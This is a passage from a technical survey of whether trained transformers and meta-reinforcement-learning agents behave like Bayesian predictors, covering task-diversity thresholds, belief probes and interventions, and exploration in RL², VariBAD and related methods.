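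This account also explains how such a network can fail on larger datasets. With ten observations of 1 at the same point, the correction becomes 0.25(10 − 11u). The exact mean is 0.909, but the estimates go to 2.5, then −1.875, and swing further away with every layer, because a correction size that suits small datasets is too large for big ones. Dividing the attention weights by their sum, as ordinary transformers do, prevents this. In simulations by Kang and colleagues, networks trained on 64 to 128 examples without this division made large errors outside that range, while networks with it remained stable. Larger datasets still need more layers for the same accuracy, because each correction removes a smaller share of the error.

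These proofs show that suitable weights exist. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not find them, although their trained networks improved with depth, as the theory predicts.

### What a small average gap can hide

Nearly all of these experiments report averages over tasks, which can hide large errors on rare tasks. Li and Teng (2026) worked out how large these errors can be in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose a network's total log loss over a sequence exceeds the exact Bayesian predictor's by η bits on average over the prior. The extra error in the network's forecasts is then also of order η on average, but on a single task with prior probability w it can be of order η/w. With an average gap of 0.01 bits, a task that makes up one training sequence in a thousand could have an excess loss of around 10 bits.

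Li and Teng prove that this limit cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Their proof takes a correct predictor and changes its forecasts only after an opening sequence that is rare overall but always occurs in one task. The predictor's average performance barely changes, but it does badly on that task for a long time. The same mathematics also covers moderate changes in the mix of tasks. If no task becomes more than ten times as common as it was in training, the error due to the network's imperfection grows by at most about a factor of ten.

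Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, found a similar contrast for networks that estimate quantities such as the average effect of a treatment. Their network takes about 0.02 seconds per dataset and returns an estimate with a confidence region. They prove that, for most populations drawn from a suitable prior, it can be as precise as any method in large samples if the number of training datasets grows roughly as the square of the prior's complexity. Under their theory, guaranteeing this for one fixed population requires the number of training datasets to grow exponentially.

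The priors in these experiments are also unusually convenient, because the exact answer has to be computable. This favours problems with short formulas or a list of possibilities that a computer can add up. Even within that range, harder priors make the match worse. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that a ten-layer transformer came close to the exact Bayesian predictor for a mixture of regression problems, but had more difficulty as the number of dimensions and mixture components grew. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a close match for mixtures of two, five and ten priors, but its comparison used only mixtures on which the exact estimator itself made sizeable errors, and "close" means close relative to those errors.

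Feder and Urbanke's experiments were also limited in size, with networks of at most 26 million parameters and sources that used at most 64 symbols. They also point out that matching losses do not establish that a network computes a posterior. A network that departs from the Bayesian answer for its training distribution may be following a different prior.

Most of the evidence concerns prediction. Of these experiments, only the four bandit tasks of Mikulik and colleagues, each with two levers and 20 pulls, required the network to choose actions. A network that predicts is scored at every step and sees the same data whatever it predicts, but a network that chooses levers sees only the results of its own choices. If it stops trying a lever too early in training, it also stops collecting the data that would correct it. Exact answers are also harder to find for action than for prediction, as in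 the maze on which Guez and colleagues tested their planner.

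## Which prior a trained network follows and how it stores its beliefs

In most of the experiments with exact answers, researchers kept drawing new tasks from the prior throughout training. A network trained on a fixed list of tasks could plausibly follow either a narrow prior over only those tasks or the broad prior they were drawn from. Suppose a network trains on only two randomly drawn coins, whose probabilities of heads are 0.25 and 0.75. A forecaster that considers only those two probabilities would have the lowest training loss. After 60 heads in 100 tosses of a new coin, it would forecast heads with probability 0.75. A forecaster with a uniform prior would say 61/102, or about 0.60, which is much better for a new coin but slightly worse for the two in the list. Minimizing training loss should therefore lead to the narrow prior, but with enough tasks in the list, networks behave as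 if they had the broad one.

### More tasks than a network will memorise

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) found this with linear regression. Each task is a list w of eight numbers, and each example pairs a random input x with an output y, the weighted sum w·x plus noise. A transformer sees up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each output from the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks from a Gaussian distribution and trained the transformer only on those, with fresh inputs and noise every time.

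Two Bayesian predictors serve as references. The *memorising predictor* has a prior over exactly the M training tasks. It averages them, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The *generalising predictor* has the Gaussian prior from which the tasks came, which makes it the same as a standard method called ridge regression:

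ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X contains the past inputs and y the past outputs.

An example with a single input shows how the two predictors differ. Suppose the training tasks are lines with slopes of 1 and 2, σ² is 0.25, and a new line has a slope of 1.6. After ten examples at x = 1 with an average output of 1.6, the memorising predictor estimates a slope of 1.98, because it gives weight only to slopes of 1 and 2, and 2 fits better. Ridge regression estimates 16/10.25, or 1.56.

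With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely matched that of the memorising predictor. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks. To check whether the network simply needed more training, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per task. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra data moved the network away from ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ tasks or more, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor would have had a lower training loss. They called the point where the effect reversed the *task-diversity threshold*. For a smaller network, it lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks.

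With 2¹⁵ tasks, the memorising predictor still did significantly worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the tasks do not fill the space densely enough to make the two priors equivalent. The threshold also rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ when the tasks went from 8 dimensions to 32, while the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the dimension.

Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task in the memorising prior with a small Gaussian cloud, choosing the width that gave the best results on new tasks. The network still outperformed this blurred predictor.

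### Generalisation that fades

Which prior a network follows also depends on when training stops. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked a two-layer transformer through training on the same kind of problem. With very few tasks, the network learned the memorising predictor directly, and with 362 or more it learned ridge regression and kept using it. With 16 to 128 tasks, it first approached ridge regression and then shifted to the memorising predictor, so its error on new tasks fell and later rose, a pattern called *transient generalisation*. Testing such a network halfway through training would have suggested that it had learned the broad prior.

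These thresholds are far below those Raventós and colleagues found, partly because the networks and noise levels differed. The regression problem alone therefore doesn't determine the number of tasks at which a network stops memorising.

Carroll and colleagues explain the change with a result from Bayesian statistics about choosing between two solutions inside one model. After n samples, the log odds in favour of the simpler solution are approximately

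Δλ log n − Δℓ n,

where Δℓ is how much lower the loss of the more complex solution is, and Δλ is how much greater its complexity is. Complexity here means the *local learning coefficient*, a kind of effective parameter count that researchers estimate by disturbing the weights slightly and measuring how much the loss rises. Suppose the complex solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a coefficient that is higher by 100. The simpler solution is then ahead until about 117,000 samples. If the difference in loss is only 0.001, it stays ahead until about 1.4 million.

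More training tasks reduce Δℓ, because the two priors become more alike, and should raise Δλ, because there is more to memorise. The measurements partly agree. The coefficient of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of the ridge networks at about the point where transience began, but it stopped rising above 32 tasks. The formula also implies that the memorising solution should always be favoured eventually, because n grows faster than log n, yet networks trained on more tasks than the threshold never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues leave the reason open. The formula may describe training only loosely, because training adjusts weights step by step and does not sample them from a posterior.

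### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same idea into numerical predictions. They trained transformers on regression, on classification, and on sequences of balls drawn from urns with unknown proportions. In all three, the networks mostly behaved like one of the two predictors or something between them. Wurgaft and colleagues model the forecast as a weighted average of the two, where the log odds on the memorising predictor are

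η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average training loss, and ΔK is a penalty for that predictor's extra complexity. Each predictor's complexity is estimated as the smallest file size obtained by compressing its code and data. The memorising predictor must store every task, so its file grows with the number of tasks. The constants α and γ, and a third that sets the weight given to complexity, come from fitting the formula to the networks' forecasts.

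Early in training, N is small and the complexity penalty outweighs the difference in loss, so the network follows the generalising predictor. It switches to the memorising predictor once the difference in loss outweighs the penalty. The formula implies that the training needed to reach this point can grow very quickly with the number of tasks. Suppose α is 0.5 and doubling the number of tasks doubles ΔK and halves ΔL. N^0.5 must then be four times as large, so the network needs 16 times as much training before it memorises.

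With only these three constants, the formula predicted the networks' forecasts very well, including in conditions not used for fitting. For regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average. Wider networks memorised more and had a smaller fitted complexity penalty. However, the account assumes that there are only two candidate predictors, does not cover the earliest part of training, and applies only to sequences from the training tasks.

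On this view, the task-diversity threshold is only the point beyond which memorising takes longer than anyone has trained. Raventós and colleagues had tried to rule this out by training their smaller network four times as long, and the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues report that their networks kept drifting slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, and they reject the earlier claim. The two findings may conflict less than they seem, because Raventós and colleagues measured the distance from ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues compared the distances from ridge regression and from the memorising predictor. A network that is still correcting other errors can get closer to both predictors at once, but approach the memorising one faster.

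### Bayesian with which prior?

Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian", meaning that it does not match the Bayesian answer for the training distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that ridge regression is exactly Bayesian for the Gaussian prior, and that the useful question is under which assumptions a network is Bayesian.

Some of this is a dispute about the word "Bayesian". Calling a network Bayesian with some prior means very little if we may choose the prior after seeing the behaviour, since by Wald's theorem almost any policy that is not plainly wasteful is optimal under some prior. The ridge result avoids this problem because the Gaussian prior was a definite candidate from the start. It contradicts the simple version of the argument from training, which assumes that a network reaches the lowest possible loss. Ortega and colleagues had listed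 that as a strong assumption, and its failure here helps the network with new tasks.

In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the weights on the two predictors depend on training and stay fixed while the network reads a sequence, so between the two extremes the formula describes a network that is not quite Bayesian about the task. In the coin example, a network halfway between the two predictors would average their forecasts of 0.75 and 0.60 after 60 heads in 100 tosses, giving about 0.67. A Bayesian who began with even odds on the two priors would forecast 0.60, because the tosses are about 55 times more probable under the uniform prior. No single prior over coins can produce the fixed average at every step. Any such prior gives heads-heads-tails and heads-tails-heads the same probability, but multiplying the averaged forecasts gives 0.0888 for the first sequence and 0.0885 for the second.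 Wurgaft and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to the choice between predictors during training, and each predictor applies it to the tasks, but the mixture as a whole does not apply it to the tasks.

### Forecasts that hide different beliefs

All of these comparisons use forecasts, and different beliefs can lead to the same forecast. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example with two unknown coefficients. One observation has inputs (1, 1) and an output of 1, so the coefficients should add up to about 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior has a single hump centred on (0.5, 0.5). Under a prior that makes most coefficients likely to be zero, it has two humps, because either coefficient alone could account for the output. The mean is still (0.5, 0.5). For a new input of (1, −1), both posteriors give a mean forecast of zero, although the first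 makes an output around zero likely and the second makes two quite different values likely. A test that compares mean forecasts, as the regression experiments did, cannot distinguish the two posteriors.

Comparing two agents' whole probability distributions for the next observation does not always reveal differences in their beliefs. Suppose one agent is sure a coin is fair, and another is sure it has either two heads or two tails, with both equally likely. Both give the first toss a 50% chance of heads. After seeing the result, the first agent still gives heads a 50% chance, while the second is certain the next toss will match the first. We can therefore tell such agents apart by comparing their predictions over a long sequence.

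*Predictive Monte Carlo* uses this idea, and needs only a model that can generate its next observation:

1. Give the model a prompt, such as a series of tosses, and draw the next toss from its forecast.
2. Add that toss to the sequence, draw another, and continue for a long time.
3. Calculate the task that the completed sequence implies, which for a coin is the proportion of heads.
4. Repeat the whole procedure many times and collect the results.

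The agent that believes in a fair coin will produce proportions near 0.5 every time. The other agent will produce all heads in half the runs and all tails in the rest. The method relies on a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. If a model's infinite sequences are exchangeable, each behaves as if the model had first drawn a task and then generated independent observations from it. The proportions are therefore a sample from the model's posterior over tasks, or from its prior if the prompt is empty.

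Aswadi and colleagues first tried this on a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. After a prompt with 5 ones in 32 tosses, the exact posterior is Beta(6, 28), with a mean of 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.064. The recovered posterior followed it closely, and with an empty prompt the recovered prior was close to uniform. The continuations need to be long because, for an exact Bayesian with this prompt, adding 100 tosses would make the spread about 12% too small, and adding 1,000 would make it 1.5% too small.

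For regression, the experimenter supplies each new input and the model supplies the output. A least-squares fit to the completed sequence then gives the implied task. With eight training tasks, the recovered prior clustered around those eight. The recovered posteriors showed both the task-diversity threshold and transient generalisation for regression, urns and sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one. In the urn experiment, the posteriors showed the shift between predictors, but comparing forecasts at the same prompt length did not.

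An important weakness of the method is that a trained network is only approximately exchangeable, and nobody has verified that the approximation is good enough. Errors can also build up as the network processes more of its own output. When Aswadi and colleagues gave the regression network a prompt from a task outside its training, the recovered posterior matched neither reference. They say they do not know whether the network had some third belief or the method failed.

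### Reading a belief from the activations

Predictive Monte Carlo shows what belief a network's outputs imply, but not whether the network stores that belief. Some researchers have looked for stored beliefs in the activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads its input. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used sequences from *hidden Markov models*, in which a hidden state changes at random and influences which symbol appears.

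Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A is most common in the first state, B in the second and C in the third. Suppose each state produces its own symbol 85% of the time and the source stays in the same state 90% of the time. If all three states are equally likely at the start, seeing an A raises the probability of the first state to 0.85. A second A raises it to 0.97, while a B after the first A lowers it to 0.36 and makes the second state the most likely, at 0.59. Each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about a different state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

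Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol without giving it the hidden states. They then fitted a *linear probe*, a formula that estimates the exact belief as a weighted sum of the network's 64 final activations. The probe's estimates reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the probe to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the fractal.

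For Mess3, each belief gives a different forecast for the next symbol, so the probe might have found only the forecast. A second source, in which different beliefs can give the same forecast, produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who knows the position in the cycle and has seen the first bit gives the second a 50% chance of being 1, whatever the first was, but must remember the first to predict the third. The exact Bayesian observer has 36 possible beliefs, many with the same forecast.

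The probe recovered these beliefs too, but only from the activations of all layers combined. Distances between the exact beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the decoded beliefs, while distances between forecasts explained only 31%. The network had therefore kept information that it did not need for the next forecast. This fits the theorem that good predictions of later events require a belief-like memory.

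### How attention could build a belief

Bayes' rule updates a belief one observation at a time, but a transformer processes a whole sequence in parallel. Its *attention* heads gather information from earlier positions and add it together, with weights that cannot be negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer could compute under this restriction. It can start from the average belief and add a separate correction for each earlier symbol:

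P(S) + Σ [ P(S | symbol s) − P(S) ],

where S is the current hidden state and the sum runs over the symbols so far.

The sum is close to Bayes' rule for short sequences, but not for long ones. In one of their sources, each state produces its own symbol 60% of the time and persists with a probability of 0.7. After two As, the sum gives the state whose symbol is A a probability of 0.75, and Bayes' rule gives it 0.73. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.93, while Bayes' rule levels off at 0.82.

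The theory predicts that a symbol's influence through attention shrinks by a constant factor with each step. Piotrowski and colleagues found this pattern in trained one-layer transformers, along with contributions that pointed towards the corners of a triangle. After attention, the activations formed a different fractal from the one formed by the exact beliefs. The next part of the layer, which works on each position separately, then transformed the activations to approximately match the exact beliefs' fractal.

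The theory also predicted when a network with one attention head would fail. If the source is more likely to move to a given other state than to stay in its current state, a symbol should count as evidence for its state at one step and against it at the next. A single head cannot do this because its attention weights are never negative. Networks with one head performed worse on such sources, and adding a second head fixed the problem. This is better evidence than a resemblance between two pictures, because changing the architecture changed the result as predicted. The theory fits less well when the symbols reveal the state very clearly.

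Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, looked for similar structure in tasks that a network could not have memorised. In one task, each sequence uses a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. After three pairs, the exact forecast gives each of the 17 remaining outputs a probability of 1/17. Training used 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, and the KL divergence between the transformer's forecasts and the exact ones was 0.0008 nats. In a second task, with a new hidden Markov model for every sequence, the divergence was 0.0001 nats.

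Agarwal and colleagues report that attention assigned nearly perpendicular directions to different hypotheses, and that the information it passed on lay along a curve ordered by the exact posterior's uncertainty. They argue that attention is useful because it can look up earlier items by their content. When a network had to recall which of 16 targets went with a given cue, a transformer scored 100%, a *state-space model* called Mamba 97.8%, and an LSTM 0.5%, about the level of guessing. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this task tests retrieval, not belief updating. An ordered curve of activations would also appear if the network tracked some other quantity that rises and falls with uncertainty.

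### Changing a belief to see what happens

A successful probe shows that an observer can recover the posterior from the activations, but not that the network uses the posterior. The same is true of a successful translation in Mikulik and colleagues' simulation test. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their network used its decoded beliefs to perform Bayesian updates.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) intervened on the same trained Mess3 network to test whether its forecast depends on the decoded belief. If it does, shifting the activations so that the probe decodes a different belief should produce the matching forecast. They fitted an ordinary probe like the original one and tried hundreds of target beliefs across the triangle. The probe decoded the beliefs almost perfectly, but shifting the activations along its directions had virtually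 no effect on the output.

The reason lies in how the fitting works. If we measure the activations along directions that vary independently, the probe gives each direction a weight of

covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty),

and an ordinary probe has no penalty. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, so its weight is 0.5. Another barely varies at all, with a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.00001, but its weight is 10. The easiest way to change the probe's reading is then to push along the nearly silent direction, which the network may ignore. A penalty of 0.01 leaves the first weight at about 0.5 and cuts the second to 0.001. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's weight.

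Emneby and colleagues therefore fitted probes with a range of penalties and chose the one whose interventions worked best:

| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the forecast after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search for directions by their effect | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The probe with a penalty was about 40 times worse than the ordinary probe at reading the belief but about 100 times better at changing the forecast. Its directions were also fairly close to those from the direct search, while the ordinary probe's were almost perpendicular to them. This is consistent with the original claim of Shai and colleagues that the activations represent the belief, but the most accurate probe did not show where the network keeps the belief it acts on. Testing the ordinary probe on new data would not have revealed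 the problem, because it still read the beliefs more accurately there than the probe with a penalty.

These interventions alter only the final activations, from which the network directly produces its forecast. In Mess3 each forecast corresponds to exactly one belief, so any set of directions that fully controls the forecast will also appear to control the belief. The experiment cannot show whether the network uses a stored belief when it reads the next symbol.

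The source with the two random bits would allow a stricter test, because many different beliefs about it give the same forecast for the next bit. An experimenter could change the network's record of the first bit in an earlier layer, check that the forecast for the second bit stays at 50%, and see whether the forecast for the third bit reverses. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a similar benchmark, in which a candidate summary of the network's state must predict how that state changes on new sequences and pass causal tests, with an untrained transformer as a comparison.

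## Agents trained by reinforcement learning to explore new tasks

A network that learns to act has to collect its own evidence, so training must also teach it which evidence is worth collecting. Two 2016 papers tried this with almost the same form of memory-based meta-learning: *RL²*, by Duan, Schulman and colleagues, and *Learning to reinforcement learn*, by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues.

At each step, the network receives its last action, the resulting reward and any new observation. In RL², it may spend several episodes on the same task. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only when the task changes. Training maximises the total reward over all these episodes, so a poor first episode can be worthwhile if it improves the later ones.

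The ideal for these agents is the Bayes-optimal policy for their mix of training tasks. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the network reaches this policy if training converges to its optimum.

### How close reward alone can bring an agent

Duan and colleagues trained networks on levers with uniformly distributed success rates and tested them on 1,000 new problems of each size. The table gives the average number of successes for some of these sizes.

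| Levers | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The Gittins index is optimal for a game that never ends, and *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) points out that a trained agent can beat it on short problems by exploiting sooner. For 50 levers and ten pulls, the best possible average is about 6.7, calculated by working backwards from the last pull. The network's 6.8 is within sampling error of this, so it was probably close to Bayes-optimal on that problem.

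With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network averaged about 25 fewer successes than the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the index's choices, and it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better policy, but reinforcement learning had not found it. The discount factor of 0.99 may have contributed, because it weakens the incentive to explore for later rewards. A reward 100 pulls away counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 400 pulls away counts 2% as much.

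Wang and colleagues trained a smaller network on tasks with two levers and 100 pulls. It had lower regret than Thompson sampling but higher regret than the Gittins index. These results are averages over the best five of 100 combinations of learning rate and discount factor, so a typical run may have done worse. When they removed the reward from the network's input, it did no better than chance.

Duan and colleagues also tested the network in random environments with ten states and five actions, where they compared it only with other algorithms. The network again did best against them when there was little time to learn. Over ten episodes it earned 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best of the other algorithms. Over 100 episodes it earned 1,913.7, less than the 1,973.9 earned by the best of the others, a variant of Thompson sampling.

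### Why training can settle on never exploring

An agent gains no reward from exploring until it can use what it finds, and it cannot practise using information it never collects. Suppose one of ten boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent can pay 0.1 to read a note identifying that box. At first, the agent opens a random box even after reading the note, so its expected return is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 if it reads the note and 0.1 if it doesn't.

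Let r be the probability that the agent reads the note, and u the probability that it follows the note after reading it. If it does not follow the note, it picks at random. Its expected reward is

r × 0.9u + (1 − r) × 0.1.

The agent reads a note with probability r and, after reading it, follows it correctly with probability u. Raising r increases the expected reward only if u is above 1/9. Raising u helps whenever r is positive, but the benefit is proportional to r. If the agent is slow to learn what the notes mean, r falls towards zero before u reaches 1/9, and the agent then has almost no chance to learn their meaning. Training ends with an expected reward of 0.1, although reading and following the note would earn 0.9. Researchers call this the coupled exploration and exploitation problem.

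Learning to explore is easier in bandits, where every pull yields both a reward and some information, than in a maze with a single target. Duan and colleagues trained agents to find a target in small mazes from images alone, and the results varied greatly with the network's random starting weights. They attributed part of the difficulty to rewards being rare and the agent having no useful way to explore at the start.

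Rewarding random behaviour early in training is a partial remedy. In their bandit experiments, Wang and colleagues added a bonus for randomness and gradually reduced it to zero. In the box example, such a bonus would keep r above zero, giving u time to grow. Another remedy is to use a training signal other than reward to teach the agent to interpret its evidence.

### An agent with a learned posterior

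In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) separated learning beliefs from learning actions. An encoder network takes the history as input and produces a probability distribution q over a short list of numbers, m, that represents the task. A decoder network uses m to predict states and rewards. The policy receives the current state and the mean and variance of q, so its actions can depend on how uncertain the agent is. This is a learned version of the Bayes-adaptive decision process, in which the belief is part of the state.

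The encoder and decoder train together to raise a lower bound on the log probability of everything that happens in a task, given the agent's actions:

log p(τ) ≥ E[log p(τ | m)] − D(q‖prior),

where τ is the full sequence of states and rewards, and the average is over values of m drawn from q. The first term is higher when m helps to predict the sequence. The second penalises q for moving away from the prior, for which Zintgraf and colleagues use the q from the previous step. Because τ includes steps that the agent has not yet taken, the encoder has to learn what the evidence so far implies about the future.

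In the box example, the encoder could learn what the notes mean from any run in which the agent read one and later found the prize, even if it found the prize by luck. This only partly solves the problem, because once an agent has stopped reading notes, its new runs can't help the encoder learn what they mean.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested the VariBAD agent on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal, where they could program the Bayes-optimal policy. That policy searches the possible cells systematically, remembers the goal, and from the second episode does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. VariBAD, averaged over 20 training runs, reached this level in the third episode. Posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps, needed six episodes because it walks to one guessed location at a time and often crosses cells it has already ruled out.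 Few other studies have compared an agent's exploration with an exact optimum outside bandit problems.

### When nobody can compute the best score

For most larger problems, a trained agent can only be compared with an agent that already knows the task. The best such agent's score is an upper limit on the Bayes-optimal score, but it can be much higher. With 50 levers and ten pulls, an agent that knew the best lever would average 9.8 successes, while the Bayes-optimal policy averages about 6.7. A trained agent that scores far below the limit may therefore still be Bayes-optimal, although one that scores close to the limit must be close to Bayes-optimal.

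Zintgraf and colleagues compared variBAD with a policy that was told the task, using simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots had to run in an unknown direction, run at an unknown speed or control a body with unknown properties. VariBAD came close to the informed policy's performance within its first episode. A robot can discover the right direction from its first few rewards, so the Bayes-optimal score on the direction task should be close to the upper limit set by the informed policy.

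However, the reference was a trained policy, not a true optimum. PEARL, a method similar to posterior sampling, slightly outperformed it in later episodes, which Zintgraf and colleagues suggest was because PEARL used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. VariBAD's result is good evidence that it adapts quickly, but does not show exactly how far it is from the Bayes-optimal policy.

### Learning from the best actions

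Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer across tasks without reinforcement learning. They showed it past actions and rewards from one task at a time and trained it to predict the best action in that task, which they knew because they had created the tasks. The transformer thus learns to copy an expert that knows the task. Once fully trained, it performs Thompson sampling if it samples its actions from its predicted probabilities.

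*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the result as three implicit steps: forming a posterior over tasks, sampling a task from it and following the best policy for that task. The transformer doesn't have to carry out these steps separately, since it only has to produce the right action probabilities. When a task requires several actions, successive actions must also suit the same sampled task, or the agent would wander back and forth as in the earlier corridor example.

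Lee and colleagues first used five levers with noisy rewards. They generated the training data by pulling levers at random frequencies that did not depend on which lever was best. The choice of lever therefore gave no information about the task, so training did not encourage the transformer to treat its own actions as evidence, an error that a network trained on an expert's record might make.

When the transformer had to pick a lever from existing data, it matched Thompson sampling and did better than choosing the lever with the highest average reward. When it collected its own data, it explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms. In another experiment, where the levers' rewards depended on a few shared features, the transformer learned to use this structure even though the algorithm that produced its training data did not.

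The ideal in this case is therefore Thompson sampling, not the Bayes-optimal policy, and more training would not make the transformer Bayes-optimal. For example, the transformer would learn never to pull a lever that reveals which lever is best but is never the best itself, because that lever would never be the right answer in training.

### Larger worlds and learned priors

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, introduced in 2023, uses memory-based training on a much larger scale. DeepMind reported that the agent adapted to unfamiliar tasks in a simulated 3D world about as quickly as people do. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as the end point of a line of work that includes RL². They discuss its use of *distillation*, in which a new network learns by imitating a trained one, and of an *automated curriculum*, which selects training tasks as the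 agent improves.

The curriculum makes the Bayes-optimal policy harder to define. In the argument from training, the prior is the mix of training tasks, and a curriculum keeps changing that mix. Even if the mix were fixed, nobody could compute the optimum for so many tasks. Human players provide a reference for speed, but they bring their own priors and may be far from optimal.

Other researchers have tried to make the agent's beliefs more exact. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) uses a network to turn each observation into features and assumes that the next state and the reward are weighted sums of those features plus noise. Bayes' rule then gives an exact posterior over the weights, using much the same calculation as ridge regression. The posterior is exact only for this simplified model, which may not describe the environment well.

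The policy also receives only the posterior means, which do not show how much the agent has left to learn, so the policy cannot in general be Bayes-optimal. When You and Kurniawati gave it the uncertainties as well, training became highly unstable.

The method matched or beat RL² and VariBAD on three MuJoCo tasks with a tenth of the training steps. Part of the advantage may come from a more data-efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, although the method also beat PEARL, which used the same algorithm. On robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, it had the highest overall success rate of the methods compared. The methods were compared only with each other, not with a task-informed or Bayes-optimal reference, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remains.

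Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, present a method that infers the task from states and rewards, without the agent's actions. They report that it adapts faster than comparable methods on MetaWorld. This can work for a robot because the change from one state to the next reveals much of what the robot did. It would fail for an agent choosing among levers, because a success is useful evidence only if the agent knows which lever it pulled.

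Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, gave Thompson sampling a prior learned from earlier tasks. Their method estimates the values of actions in each past task, then centres the prior on the average of these estimates and sets its width from their spread. It then widens the prior slightly, because an agent with too narrow a prior would give too little weight to new data.

Zhou and colleagues compared their method with a reference version of the same algorithm that knew the true prior, so the comparison measures the extra regret from having to learn the prior, not the regret from using Thompson sampling. In a simulation that recommended products to a series of customers, an agent that learned nothing from earlier customers ended with 32% more regret than their method. Their method also slightly outperformed the reference. They attribute this partly to errors in the reference's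 prior, which they had estimated indirectly.

### Short horizons and unfamiliar tasks

The value of exploring depends on how many steps remain, so training a network only on short tasks does not reward the exploration that a longer task requires.

Duan and colleagues trained an agent to navigate mazes, giving it two episodes in each. The average length of its successful paths fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. When they let it continue, the average rose slightly, to 43.9 by the fifth episode. The agent also sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. In small mazes, it did at least as well in the second episode as in the first in 92% of cases, compared with 71% in mazes larger than those used in training.

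Zintgraf and colleagues expect two failures when test tasks come from outside the training distribution. The encoder may produce the wrong posterior, and the policy may act poorly on a posterior unlike any in its training. Soufi Enavati and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents usually struggled with a new robot-arm task even after training on 45 others.

Some changes of task don't test these weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained agents on pairs of levers with success rates of 25% and 75%, then tested them on easier and harder pairs, such as 40% and 60%. In each pair, the two rates add to 100%, so a success on one lever is the same evidence as a failure on the other. Both levers are equally informative, and the best policy is always to pull whichever one the results so far favour. An agent that learned this policy on one pair would be optimal on all of them, even if its beliefs about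 the rates were wrong.

### Changing the training to change the ideal

A Bayes-optimal agent considers only average reward, and Grau-Moya and colleagues showed that changes to the training procedure can produce agents that also respond to risk and to unfamiliar situations. To make an agent sensitive to risk, they altered the probabilities of outcomes during training according to the agent's own estimates of their value:

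ρ(o | a) ∝ P(o | a) exp(βV(o)),

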